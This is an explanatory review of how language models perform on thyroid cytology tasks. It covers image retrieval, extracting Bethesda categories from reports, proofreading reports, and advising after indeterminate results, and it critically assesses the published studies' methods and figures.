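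None of the classifiers above uses a language model. In *Enhancing Thyroid Cytology Diagnosis with RAG-Optimized LLMs and Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), Al-Asi, Reynolds and colleagues combined the two at the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville, Florida. They used Llama 3.2 Vision, a Meta model that accepts images, with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's prompt.

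An image encoder turns a picture of the cells into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. The software compares the new list, A, with each stored list, B, by their cosine similarity, A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It then retrieves the five closest cases, with their diagnoses and Bethesda categories, and gives them to Llama as context to interpret the new image.

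The test set had 36 slides from 13 patients. Nine patients had AUS, two had follicular neoplasm, one had a benign result and one had papillary carcinoma. A person picked one region with abnormal follicular cells from each slide, so the system did not have to search for them.

Al-Asi and colleagues scored the answers in several ways, including top-1, which counts an answer as correct if the first-ranked result has the right label, and top-5, which counts it as correct if any of the first five does. The best encoder was UNI, trained on more than 100 million images of tissue. The table compares its results for the Bethesda category and the final diagnosis with those of ViT-32, a general-purpose encoder. The slide counts are calculated from the published proportions.

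| Encoder and task | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, Bethesda category | 27 of 36 (75%) | 30 (83%) | 34 (94%) |
| UNI, final diagnosis | 25 of 36 (69%) | 29 (81%) | 33 (92%) |
| ViT-32, Bethesda category | 12 of 36 (33%) | 13 (36%) | 13 (36%) |
| ViT-32, final diagnosis | 9 of 36 (25%) | 11 (31%) | 12 (33%) |

Always answering "AUS" would have been right for nine of the 13 patients, or 69%. The paper doesn't give the number of AUS slides, but each patient had two to five slides, so there must have been between 18 and 28. Always answering "AUS" would have scored between 50% and 78% on the slides, and about 69% if they were evenly spread across patients, so UNI's 75% may be no better.

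The top-5 score of 94% is even less useful for judging a diagnosis. If the five results include AUS, benign and malignant cases, the answer counts as correct whichever of the three is right, but the doctor still has to choose between them. If most cases in the collection were AUS, the five results could also easily include the right label by chance. ViT-32's low top-5 score suggests that chance alone didn't produce UNI's result, but the paper doesn't describe the mix of cases in the collection.

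A more serious concern is that the system may have matched slides from the same patient. Every patient had at least two slides, and Al-Asi and colleagues don't mention excluding a patient's other slides from the search or using a separate set of reference patients. Two slides from the same needle biopsy have the same cells and stain, and usually much the same background, so an encoder could easily match them. The retrieved slide would then supply the patient's own category and diagnosis, and the scores would partly measure how well the system matches slides from the same patient. The developers could rule this out by repeating the test with each patient's other slides excluded from the search.

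The study also can't show what Llama contributed. Al-Asi and colleagues compare encoders, but they don't compare Llama's answers with and without the retrieved cases, or compare those answers with the label of the closest match. A simple program that copied that label might have done just as well. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and plan a larger study.

### What a language model could add to a classifier's output

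A language model that receives only a classifier's score or category has no other information about the cells. It can put "0.14" into a sentence, but it can't recover the five worrying patches whose scores were averaged into that number. It could add something if the developers also gave it the individual patch scores, the number of cell groups and the reason the classifier abstained. The draft report could then distinguish a sample with too few cells from one with plenty of cells and mixed features. The first patient probably needs another FNA, while a molecular test might be more useful for the second.

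A language model can also use facts from the patient's record that a slide-only classifier lacks, such as a low TSH or known thyroiditis. An ordinary statistical model like the one in Cai and colleagues' study may be better for estimating the risk, because its developers can check its probabilities against outcomes. The language model could extract the facts from the record and explain the result, as long as it copied the probability unchanged.

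The best evidence for such a combination comes from ultrasound. Su and colleagues tested ThyGPT, which lets radiologists question a language model about a computer's analysis of a scan. Six radiologists read images of 3,376 nodules, and their average AUROC rose from 0.805 without help to 0.908 with ThyGPT. In a simulation using old scans and the study's own management rules, the share of nodules recommended for FNA would have fallen from 64% to 23%. The radiologists also read the scans with heatmaps, which mark the areas that influenced the computer's analysis. A cytology study could use the same design, comparing readers who see only the classifier's score and marked regions with readers who also have the language model.

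## Can a language model reliably read and check written cytology reports?

A language model can probably read a cytology report reliably when the report covers one nodule and states the Bethesda category. Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model on Bethesda cytology reports, so the evidence comes from thyroid ultrasound reports, surgical pathology reports and a few other kinds. Models usually copied stated facts correctly, but they did less well with vague wording, with reports that covered several nodules or specimens, and when they had to work out a category from a description. When they checked reports for planted errors, they caught most of them but missed many of certain kinds.

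### Copying a category or working one out

A hospital could use a language model to extract Bethesda categories from ten years of reports and calculate its own risk of malignancy for each category. If a report contains the words "atypia of undetermined significance" (AUS), the model only has to find and copy them, and a person can check the result in seconds. If the cytopathologist described the cells but gave no category, the model has to infer one, and the description may not contain enough information. For example, "microfollicles are present" doesn't say what share of the cells are in microfollicles, and the choice between AUS and follicular neoplasm can depend on that share. Two cytopathologists might well choose different categories from the same sentence, so there isn't always a correct answer to check the model's answer against.

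A laboratory could also use a model to check each new report for contradictions and missing parts before the cytopathologist signs it. The model would have to detect problems that nobody has pointed out, without raising too many false alarms.

The study closest to a direct test used older software. In *Nationwide trends and the impact of an oncology hospital network*, van der Ven, van Erning and colleagues (2025) collected the pathologists' conclusions from all 149,515 thyroid FNAs in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2021. A text-matching program searched for phrases such as "Bethesda cat II", allowing for spelling mistakes, and found a category in 69.1% of the reports. For the rest, they trained a simple statistical model to predict the category from the words in the conclusion.

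That model was right 82.5% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the roughly 46,200 reports without a stated category, it would have misclassified about 8,000 of them, a large number compared with the 11,372 samples that the study counts as AUS. The real error rate could be higher, because the group could only measure accuracy on reports that stated a category, and those were mostly more recent.

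The share of Dutch reports with a Bethesda category rose from 3.5% in 2010 to 95.2% in 2021. A laboratory that codes only its recent reports will therefore seldom need to infer the category, and text matching may be enough for a short report on one nodule. A language model is more useful when the report contains both the right category and a wrong one, such as an old result.

### Ultrasound scores and surgical reports

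Watts, Pournik and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing diagnostic precision*, gave ChatGPT-4 the rules of the British U classification and 14,248 thyroid ultrasound reports from Birmingham hospitals. The model's scores agreed with those of expert reviewers in 97.7% of cases. It did not have the scores that clinicians had assigned, so it probably had to infer at least some of them from the descriptions, which is harder than copying them. But the remaining 2.3% is still about 330 reports, and agreement could be lower for the rarer scores without much effect on the overall figure, since most thyroid nodules look benign.

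When a report described several nodules, the model identified the highest score 98.1% of the time, which is useful for deciding whether the patient needs an FNA at all. A cytology database requires the harder task of matching each result to the right nodule.

FastChat-T5, a much smaller model with three billion parameters, did worse on surgical reports. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, Lee, Vaid and colleagues (2025) ran it on their own hospital's computers in New York so that patient data stayed in the hospital. They asked it 12 questions about each of 84 thyroid cancer reports. Its answers matched each human reviewer's 89% of the time, while the two reviewers matched each other 99% of the time. The model took about 20 minutes for the whole set, and the reviewers took 115 and 171 minutes.

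The model nearly always agreed with the reviewers on whether the cancer had invaded blood vessels (99%), but less often on the size of the main tumour (82% and 84%). It often gave the size of something else instead, such as the whole thyroid lobe. Agreement was lowest on whether any cervical lymph nodes were present, where the model matched the first reviewer 76% of the time. The paper's table gives 100% for the second reviewer, which must be a misprint, because the two reviewers agreed with each other on 99% of these answers and the paper's overall total also fits 76%. The researchers suspect that the question's wording caused the disagreement, since pathologists rarely write "cervical" in these reports.

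The design also made some mistakes more likely. FastChat-T5 could take in only a limited amount of text, so for long reports the software gave it just the three passages most similar to the question. If the tumour size was in another passage, the model never received it. Current models can take in a whole pathology report at once, which removes this problem.

Fung, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a named entity framework for thyroid cancer staging and risk level*, used four small models to extract facts such as tumour size and lymph node involvement, then used spreadsheet formulas to calculate the cancer stage and the risk of recurrence. The models did not have to apply the staging rules, and a person could trace a wrong stage back to the wrongly extracted fact. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for a majority vote across the models and prompts.

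| Reports | Recurrence risk | Cancer stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the method | 100% | 94.1% |
| 289 others from the same public collection | 95.2–95.5% | 98.1% |
| 35 cases invented by surgeons in the Hong Kong style | 88.5% | 90.4–92.9% |

The 98.1% for stage is less remarkable than it looks because 255 of the 289 patients had stage I disease, so always answering "stage I" would have been right for 88% of them. Patients were spread more evenly across levels of recurrence risk, so the 95% for that task is stronger evidence. Scores fell on the invented cases, which had a different format and divided the facts between an operation record and a pathology report. A laboratory can expect a similar drop when it applies a method developed on another hospital's reports.

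Specially trained extractors can still outperform newer general-purpose models. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on 53 lung pathology reports without training them for the task. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 for an extractor trained on labelled reports. The best general-purpose model found 95% of the facts, but its F1 score implies that about one in six of the values it returned was wrong. Tumour size was again a weak point.

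### Inferring a category from a description

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in Interpreting Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Text*, gave the two models written descriptions of 1,063 nodules and asked them to assign each one a category on the Chinese ultrasound scale. Weighted kappa with the radiologists was 0.77 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.69 for ChatGPT-4o. The radiologists had seen the images, so some of the disagreement may come from details they never wrote down. DeepSeek-R1's agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the three hospitals.

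Each model answered every question five times, and both were very consistent (about 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Each model's answers matched one another more closely than they matched the radiologists' answers. Repeating a question won't expose most errors, because the model tends to give the same wrong answer again. Xie and colleagues also included only one nodule per patient, which made the test easier in that respect than reading many real reports.

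In *Comparing ChatGPT 4.0's Performance in Interpreting Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Reports*, an inexperienced human reader agreed with experts more closely than ChatGPT did on 100 invented reports. The model was inconsistent about the nodules' composition and margins.

Language models can infer categories well from written features when a guideline links the two by explicit rules. *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025) describes two models fine-tuned to extract the features of pancreatic cysts from CT and MRI reports. They did so with 97 to 98% accuracy, and on 100 cases their risk categories agreed almost perfectly with those of radiologists (kappa about 0.89). Parts of the Bethesda system are also explicit rules, such as the minimum number of follicular cells, but a model can apply that rule only if the cytopathologist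 wrote down the count.

### What goes wrong in real reports

Reports with several nodules are difficult even for otherwise accurate systems. Culié, Schiappa and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Thyroid Pathology With Artificial Intelligence*, trained an older type of neural network to extract 42 facts from French thyroid records. It scored above 90% for 30 of them and 100% for tumour stage, but its F1 score for the number of nodules was only 32%, so it can't be trusted to match each nodule with its result.

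Cytopathologists often mention an earlier FNA in the comment, and a model may also mistake that FNA's category for the current one. The copied words are in the report, so checking only that they appear somewhere will miss the mistake.

Hedged wording is difficult for a language model because the most alarming term in a sentence may be a diagnosis the cytopathologist was unwilling to make. For example, "papillary carcinoma cannot be excluded" is not a diagnosis of cancer. In the staging study, all four models made mistakes about whether a tumour had grown beyond the thyroid, partly because pathologists had written phrases such as "focally present" without saying whether the growth was visible to the naked eye. Taking a majority vote is little help if most of the models misread the same phrase. The prompt also has to allow "not stated" as an answer, because that is sometimes the correct output.

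Names from earlier editions are another source of error. A model could easily mistake "follicular lesion of undetermined significance" (FLUS), the old alternative to AUS, for follicular neoplasm. It could also put "suspicious for a follicular neoplasm", an old name for category IV, in category V. *Evaluating diagnostic accuracy and agreement of TI-RADS scoring in thyroid nodules*, a paper from October 2024, still lists both terms. It also counts nondiagnostic samples as "indeterminate", which many other papers do not.

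Risk figures can be out of date too, even in a respected source. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* use the 2017 edition of the Bethesda system, with a note that the third edition's risks differ slightly.

A patient's cancer stage can depend on which edition of the staging system is used. Of the 289 patients in Fung and colleagues' main validation set, 172 had stage I disease under the seventh edition of the American system and 255 under the eighth, largely because the age threshold rose from 45 to 55. Fung and colleagues warn that both their extraction method and their rules may need updating when new editions appear. For the same reason, a Bethesda database should keep the original wording and the edition beside each converted category.

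### One report with two nodules

The following invented report contains several of these traps.

> Thyroid FNA, 12 May 2026
>
> A. Right lobe, 2.4 cm: follicular lesion of undetermined significance. Sparse sample, mostly microfollicles.
>
> B. Left lobe, 1.6 cm: benign, consistent with follicular nodular disease.
>
> Comment: FNA of the left nodule in March 2022 was suspicious for a follicular neoplasm (Bethesda IV). Suggest repeat FNA of the right nodule.

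The table compares a correct extraction with a wrong one that could pass a quick look.

| Field | Correct | Plausible but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right nodule, current category | AUS (III) | Follicular neoplasm (IV) |
| Right nodule, AUS subtype | Not stated | AUS-other |
| Left nodule, current category | Benign (II) | Follicular neoplasm (IV) |
| Left nodule, earlier category | Follicular neoplasm (IV), March 2022 | None |

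In the wrong version, the model has read "follicular lesion" as follicular neoplasm. It has also given the left nodule the report's only Bethesda numeral, which belongs to the 2022 sample. A program that took the highest category in the text would make the same mistake. "AUS-other" is a reasonable guess, because sparse microfollicles belong in that group, but the cytopathologist didn't write it. If the hospital wants the subtype, the database should mark it as inferred.

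An ordinary program would catch both wrong categories if the model had to copy the exact words that support each current category. The program would check that the words come from the diagnosis line for that nodule, and that a fixed list of old and new names links them to the category the model gave. It would reject the answer for the left nodule because "suspicious for a follicular neoplasm" is in the comment rather than in line B, and category IV for the right nodule because the list links the words in line A to AUS. A person would then look at the report. These checks would not help if the cytopathologist had typed the two results under the wrong letters.

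Developers have used similar safeguards for other cancers. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (2026) describes software that takes a tumour's grade from a labelled field if there is one, and otherwise uses less specific wording. Its developers compared the extracted values with the original reports and revised the rules until they found no more errors in the reports they checked. In an interview with The Pathologist, Ghulam Rasool describes a system in which several language models extract each fact independently and other models compare the answers with the report. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but the checking models could misread the report in the same way as the first models.

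### Finding errors before the report goes out

Most tests of models as proofreaders use reports in which researchers have planted errors. *Harnessing GPT-4 for automated error detection in pathology reports* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 350 cancer reports containing 400 planted errors and another 350 left unchanged. GPT-4 found 88% of the errors and the best senior pathologist found 95%. GPT-4 also had a higher false-positive rate, 2.3% against 0.3%. *An assessment of ChatGPT in error detection for thyroid ultrasound reports* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o caught 180 of 200 errors and the best senior physician caught 186, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement between readers was low (kappa 0 to 0.31), so a model and a physician together might catch more than either alone.

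In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) got worse results with subtler errors. They made four copies of each of 256 radiology reports and put a different kind of error in each copy. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the copies overall, but its detection rate varied greatly by type of error.

| Planted error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
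|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location, such as left for right | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradiction that affects the diagnosis | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

The errors in the last two rows are closest to those a cytology laboratory would want to catch, such as a benign category beside a description with no follicular cells, or a malignant result with advice to rescan in a year. But every report in the test contained an error, so a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%.

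Most reports are correct, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports contain an error, a model detects errors as well as GPT-4 did for Yang and colleagues, and the 2.3% false-positive rate applies to each correct report. The model would find about nine of the errors and raise about 23 false alarms. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, reduced this problem by having a model check reports in three passes. In a set of 1,000 consecutive radiology reports, this cut the number needing human review from 192 to 88 without reducing error detection.

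A language model cannot detect some errors from the report alone. If a cytopathologist names the wrong lobe throughout, the report is consistent, and the model needs the ultrasound request to find the mistake. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* describes an earlier radiology system that compared the side named in each report with the hospital's structured data and flagged mismatches for correction.

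*From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, a study of ultrasound reports, found that missing information is harder to spot than a wrong statement. A laboratory can prevent many omissions in Bethesda reports without a language model by using a form that the cytopathologist can't sign until each nodule has a location and a category, and each AUS result has a subtype.

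## Can a language model be trusted to advise after an indeterminate result?

Judging by the tests published so far, a language model cannot be trusted to advise on its own after an indeterminate result. The models often recommended something that a guideline allows, but their advice changed with the wording of the prompt and from one model version to the next. One system recommended surgery in more than half of the cases where the surgeon did not. Very few of the test cases had an indeterminate result, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

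### What the guidelines allow

A patient with AUS can have a repeat FNA, a molecular test, ultrasound surveillance or a diagnostic lobectomy. Several of the studies below judge a model's advice against the guidelines of the American Thyroid Association (ATA), a society of thyroid specialists. The latest guideline for adult nodules on the society's list (*ATA® Guidelines Development*) dates from 2015. The 2025 update, *2025 American Thyroid Association Management Guidelines for Adult Patients* (Ringel, Sosa and colleagues, 2025), starts from a diagnosis of cancer. If a doctor asks a model what the 2025 guideline recommends for an AUS nodule, the model should answer that the guideline doesn't cover such nodules.

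The table summarizes the 2015 advice, as given in the ATA's quick-reference guide, *DTC Thyroid Nodules*.

| Option | After AUS | After follicular neoplasm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat FNA | May come before a choice between surveillance and surgery | Not listed |
| Molecular testing | May come before a choice between surveillance and surgery | May come before a decision on surgery |
| Surveillance | Acceptable if there was no further test or it was inconclusive | Not listed |
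| Surgery | Acceptable if there was no further test or it was inconclusive | Long-established standard |

For AUS, the choice depends on the patient's clinical risk factors and preference, and on the ultrasound appearance. Any of the four options can be correct, so a model can follow the guideline and still give a particular patient poor advice. For follicular neoplasm, the American Thyroid Association also asks doctors to consider the patient's informed preference before choosing a molecular test over surgery.

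According to *Current State of Molecular Cytology in Thyroid Nodules*, a repeat FNA moves 60 to 70% of indeterminate nodules to a different category and is benign in about half. But *Genomic Profiling of Thyroid Nodules* cautions against relying too much on a benign repeat, because one report found that cancer was no rarer among patients who had surgery after such a result than in its comparison group. Those patients presumably had surgery because something else was worrying, so the finding may not apply to most people with a benign repeat.

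### What molecular tests measure

The simplest molecular tests look for a single mutation, such as BRAF V600E. This mutation changes one amino acid in a protein that relays growth signals, which keeps the protein switched on. *A Systematic Review of the Diagnostic Role of BRAF V600E Testing* (Saleem, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) lists a large study in which 98.5% of AUS nodules with the mutation were cancer. A negative result is much less informative because many cancers lack the mutation, including most that are not papillary carcinoma.

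Broader tests examine many genes at once. Saleem and colleagues report that one of them, ThyroSeq v3, had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 82% in a blinded multicentre study of 286 samples with AUS or follicular neoplasm. Afirma, another widely used test, measures gene activity and classifies the overall pattern as benign or suspicious.

"Molecular testing: negative" in a patient's record can mean different things depending on the test. In one study that looked for BRAF, RAS and TERT mutations, a negative result had a predictive value of 85.4% for AUS, which leaves a cancer risk of about 15%. A language model that summarizes the record needs to include the test's name, or report that it is missing.

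ATA guidance also recommends telling patients about the limits of molecular testing and the uncertainty about its long-term consequences, according to *Preoperative Molecular Markers in Thyroid Nodules*. The same review describes two studies in which molecular test results changed the management of only about 8% of patients. Those studies used older tests, so current tests may change management more often.

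### One negative test at two clinics

Suppose two clinics each send 1,000 AUS nodules for ThyroSeq v3. At the first clinic, 10% of the nodules are cancer, and at the second, 40%. These figures are realistic, since Saleem and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 48% for AUS. If r is the risk before the test, the risk after a negative result is:

r × (1 − sensitivity) / [r × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − r) × specificity]

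At the first clinic, the test is negative for 6 of the 100 cancers and 738 of the 900 harmless nodules, so 6 of the 744 nodules with a negative result (0.8%) are cancer. The table gives the same calculation for the second clinic and for the third edition's average risk of 22%.

| Risk before the test | Cancers with a negative result | Harmless nodules with a negative result | Risk after a negative result | Risk after a positive result |
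|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 738 | 0.8% | 37% |
| 22% | 13 | 640 | 2.0% | 60% |
| 40% | 24 | 492 | 4.7% | 78% |

A chatbot that used the textbook average would tell every patient with a negative result that her cancer risk was 2%. At the second clinic, the actual risk is more than twice as high, and slightly above the 4% for operated nodules with a benign cytology result. Surveillance may still be sensible, but the patient has a stronger reason to keep her follow-up appointments. At the first clinic, the chatbot would tell patients with a positive result that their nodule was probably cancer (a 60% risk) when it was probably harmless (a 37% risk of cancer).

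The test may also perform worse in practice than it did in the study. *Thyroid Nodules with Indeterminate Cytology and Negative Molecular Profile* (2025) notes that false-negative rates in routine care are not well defined. If the sensitivity were 85%, the risk after a negative result would be 2% at the first clinic and 11% at the second.

A clinic's own risk of malignancy for an indeterminate category is one of the most useful facts to put in the prompt. The estimate should cover all nodules in the category, not only those that surgeons removed. An ordinary program can then do the calculation, and the language model can explain the result.

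### Two AUS cases and 201 endocrinologists

The most direct test of advice after an AUS result is a Greek study, *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026). It compared chatbots with 201 endocrinologists on 12 invented cases, two about AUS nodules and ten about known papillary carcinoma. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in April 2024 and again in March 2025, when they added DeepSeek.

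Both AUS patients were 65-year-old women with a 2.5 cm nodule. They differed only in their score on the European ultrasound scale, where category 4 carries a cancer risk of 6 to 17% and category 5 carries a risk of 26 to 87%.

| | Ultrasound category 4 | Ultrasound category 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Endocrinologists | Repeat FNA 61%, molecular testing 20%, lobectomy 7%, total thyroidectomy 12% | Repeat FNA 23%, molecular testing 14%, lobectomy 9%, total thyroidectomy 54% |
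| Chatbots, April 2024 | All three: molecular testing | All three: molecular testing |
| Chatbots, March 2025 | ChatGPT: repeat FNA; the others: molecular testing | ChatGPT: molecular testing; the others: lobectomy |

Effraimidis and colleagues judged that the guidelines supported either a repeat FNA or molecular testing in both cases. By that standard, Gemini and Copilot did worse on the second case when they switched to lobectomy. But their new answer is defensible, because among the nodules operated on in Łódź, AUS nodules in the most suspicious ultrasound class had a high cancer rate. Lobectomy is also less drastic than removing the whole thyroid, which the endocrinologists chose most often and which leaves a patient needing thyroid hormone tablets for life. The survey didn't offer surveillance as an option for these cases.

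ChatGPT and Copilot each matched the guidelines in eight of the 12 cases at first and in ten later. Gemini went from five to six, and DeepSeek matched seven. The chatbots' first answers agreed with the endocrinologists' most popular choice in at most three cases. This doesn't necessarily count against the chatbots, because the endocrinologists' most popular choice matched the guidelines in only about half of the cases. Many endocrinologists preferred more extensive treatment than the guidelines recommend. For example, 47% would have removed the whole thyroid for a 7 mm papillary carcinoma with no suspicious lymph nodes.

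Over 11 months, ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. A hospital that had approved one of these chatbots in 2024 would have been getting different advice in some cases a year later, possibly without knowing it. But the researchers don't report asking the same question several times on the same day, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between answers rather than an effect of new versions.

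### EndoGPT and the operations it added

In *EndoGPT*, Shah, Kuo and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for thyroid nodules at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. They gave GPT-4o the 2015 ATA guideline and software that retrieved the passages most relevant to each patient. For each case, the model wrote five separate plans from the clinic note, and a second assistant combined their most common elements into one. The researchers tried the system on 25 cases, wrote instructions to prevent the errors they found, then tested it on 50 new cases.

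EndoGPT agreed with the expert surgeon on 93% of diagnoses, on whether to operate in 82% of cases, and on which operation in 69% of the cases where the surgeon recommended one. The 93% and 69% figures count partial agreement as half. The surgeon recommended surgery for 36 of the 50 patients, so a program that always advised surgery would have agreed on whether to operate in 72% of cases.

| | Surgeon advised surgery | Surgeon advised against or wanted an FNA first |
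|---|---|---|
| EndoGPT advised surgery | 35 | 8 |
| EndoGPT did not | 1 | 6 |

In eight of the nine disagreements, EndoGPT recommended surgery and the surgeon did not. It agreed with the surgeon in only 6 of the 14 cases where surgery could wait or wasn't needed. The count may omit a ninth unnecessary operation, because the paper scores one case as agreement even though it describes EndoGPT recommending removal of the whole thyroid and the surgeon recommending an FNA.

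Shah and colleagues suspect that their instructions caused some of these errors. After the trial cases, they had told the system to consider surgery for benign nodules that press on the windpipe or other structures, and it then recommended surgery for such nodules before anyone had sampled them. An instruction that fixes one kind of error can cause another, so a revised prompt should also be tested on cases where the right advice is to wait.

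Two of the disagreements about surgery involved indeterminate nodules. The first patient had follicular neoplasm, and EndoGPT recommended a lobectomy while the surgeon wanted a repeat FNA. EndoGPT's advice was the ATA's standard option, so an expert panel might have accepted both answers. The second patient had AUS and a negative molecular test. EndoGPT recommended a lobectomy, and the surgeon recommended surveillance. If the test was as accurate as ThyroSeq v3 and the patient's risk of cancer before the test was 22%, surgeons who followed EndoGPT's advice for similar patients would remove about 49 harmless nodules for every cancer.

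*ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and DeepSeek R1 in preoperative decision-making for thyroid surgery* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also compared models with surgeons, but all 123 patients, in Guangzhou, had surgery, so the study tested which operation to choose, not whether to operate. The models agreed with the five-surgeon team on how much of the thyroid to remove in 62 to 67% of cases. When the plan for the lymph nodes also had to match, agreement fell to 56% for DeepSeek, 48% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini.

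The researchers repeated each question until a model gave the same answer twice in a row, and counted that answer as its decision. This makes the models look more decisive than they would to a doctor who asks once. It would have been more useful to report for how many patients a model needed more than two attempts.

### Tests that used ultrasound, not cytology

Some of the most quoted results on thyroid advice concern an earlier decision, whether a nodule needs an FNA. In *The Large Language Model GPT-4 Compared to Guidelines on Thyroid Nodule Management*, Flory, Petrov and Tuttle (2025) gave GPT-4 100 invented patients whose nodules had been found by chance. They varied the patients' age, illnesses and preferences, and the nodules' size and appearance. They also tried five prompts. In the first four, they asked the model simply to decide, to minimize unnecessary biopsies, to follow the ATA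 guidelines, or to follow TI-RADS, an American ultrasound scoring system. In the fifth, they also included a 225-word summary of the TI-RADS rules.

For intermediate-risk nodules, the advice depended heavily on the prompt.

| Nodule size | Lowest rate of biopsy advice | Highest rate of biopsy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 1.5 cm | 13% (TI-RADS with summary) | 33% (three other prompts) |
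| 1.5 to 2.5 cm | 9% (minimize biopsies) | 63% (TI-RADS with summary) |
| Over 2.5 cm | 31% (minimize biopsies) | 96% (TI-RADS with summary) |

The difference between 9% and 63% shows how much a hospital could change its biopsy rate with a sentence or two that patients never see. The researchers had asked for fewer biopsies, so the lower figure is not simply an error. The 63% is arguably more worrying, because TI-RADS recommends a biopsy for intermediate-risk nodules of 1.5 cm or larger, and a model that applied the summary strictly would have recommended one for every patient in that row. Some exceptions may have been sensible, since GPT-4 was less likely to recommend a biopsy for patients with severe illnesses such as end-stage heart failure. The study is a conference abstract, and its percentages are imprecise because each row covers only some of the 100 patients.

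In Xie and colleagues' multicentre study of ultrasound reports, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also chose between follow-up and an FNA for each nodule. Each model's choice matched the clinician's in 81% of cases (kappa 0.61). The reports included the radiologist's risk category, so part of the task was to apply the usual rule for that category. Agreement was lower when the choice was an FNA (about 75%) than when it was follow-up (about 86%). It also varied by hospital, with GPT-4o's kappa ranging from 0.34 to 0.67.

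When asked repeatedly, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were about as consistent on management (kappa 0.85) as on risk categories. When asked directly whether a nodule was benign or malignant, DeepSeek-R1 was also consistent (0.87), but GPT-4o was much less so (0.61), so a patient who asked GPT-4o twice about the same report could get opposite answers.

Xie and colleagues checked language models' benign-or-malignant answers for 306 nodules with a definite diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified 88% of the cancers but only 51% of the benign nodules, while GPT-4o identified 69% and 57%. Where 10% of nodules are malignant, a "benign" answer from GPT-4o would lower the risk of cancer only to about 6%, although the researchers argue that both models could be good at ruling out cancer where it is rare. The study excluded nodules whose only diagnosis was AUS, follicular neoplasm or suspicious for malignancy,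 so it gives no evidence about advice after those results.

A doctor's confidence in a model is a poor substitute for such measurements. In *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment*, which also used ultrasound scoring, clinicians gave DeepSeek-R1's recommendations the highest ratings even though GPT-4o was more accurate.

### When patients ask

Many patients see their results before they speak to a doctor, and a chatbot can immediately explain an unfamiliar term. In *Thyroid Nodule Experts Evaluating ChatGPT’s Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, Moise, Tatar and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 four questions about each Bethesda category: what it means, whether the patient has cancer, what the options are, and which is best. Five specialists in Montreal rated the 24 answers for consistency with guidelines on a scale from 1 (under 50% consistent) to 4 (at least 90%).

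The average score was 3.38. Surprisingly, the answers about AUS scored highest, at 3.65, compared with 3.35 for follicular neoplasm and 2.95 for malignant results, possibly because the guidelines allow so many options after AUS that a general list is almost bound to be consistent with them. But the specialists indicated in only 8 of their 20 ratings of the AUS answers that they would be comfortable recommending ChatGPT as an addition to a consultation.

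The questions also included only the Bethesda category. Without the nodule's size, the ultrasound score, the AUS subtype or any molecular result, ChatGPT could not have known which option was best for a particular patient. A good reply would have asked for the missing facts or referred the patient to her doctor.

*Can large language models address unmet patient information needs* (Raghunathan, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from two GPT models with verified physicians' answers to 33 questions about thyroid disease on Reddit. Seven clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source. GPT-4 scored higher than the physicians for accuracy (3.66 against 2.71 out of 4) and empathy (3.14 against 2.37). The raters ranked a GPT answer first 95% of the time.

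Physicians on Reddit are volunteers who often write only a few lines, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a patient's own doctor would explain her result. The quality scale also favoured long answers, because it gave the top score to answers with information beyond what the patient had asked for. Moise and colleagues, however, consider ChatGPT's long answers a problem because they can be hard to take in. Neither study tested whether patients understood the answers or made better decisions afterwards.

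Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model that rewrites thyroid cytology reports for patients. Rewriting a report is harder than answering a general question because the model has to preserve the report's uncertainty. "Atypia of undetermined significance" is especially easy to distort. A patient could take it to mean that the finding is insignificant, or conclude from "atypia" that she probably has cancer. The table gives invented examples of such errors and of wording that avoids them.

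| Result | Too reassuring | Too alarming | Fairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUS | "The changes in your cells are not significant." | "You have abnormal cells that could be turning into cancer." | "Some cells look slightly unusual. Most nodules with this result are harmless, but you need to discuss the next step." |
| Follicular neoplasm | "You have a benign growth." | "You have a tumour and need surgery." | "Harmless nodules and some cancers can both look like this. The cells alone can't show which one you have." |
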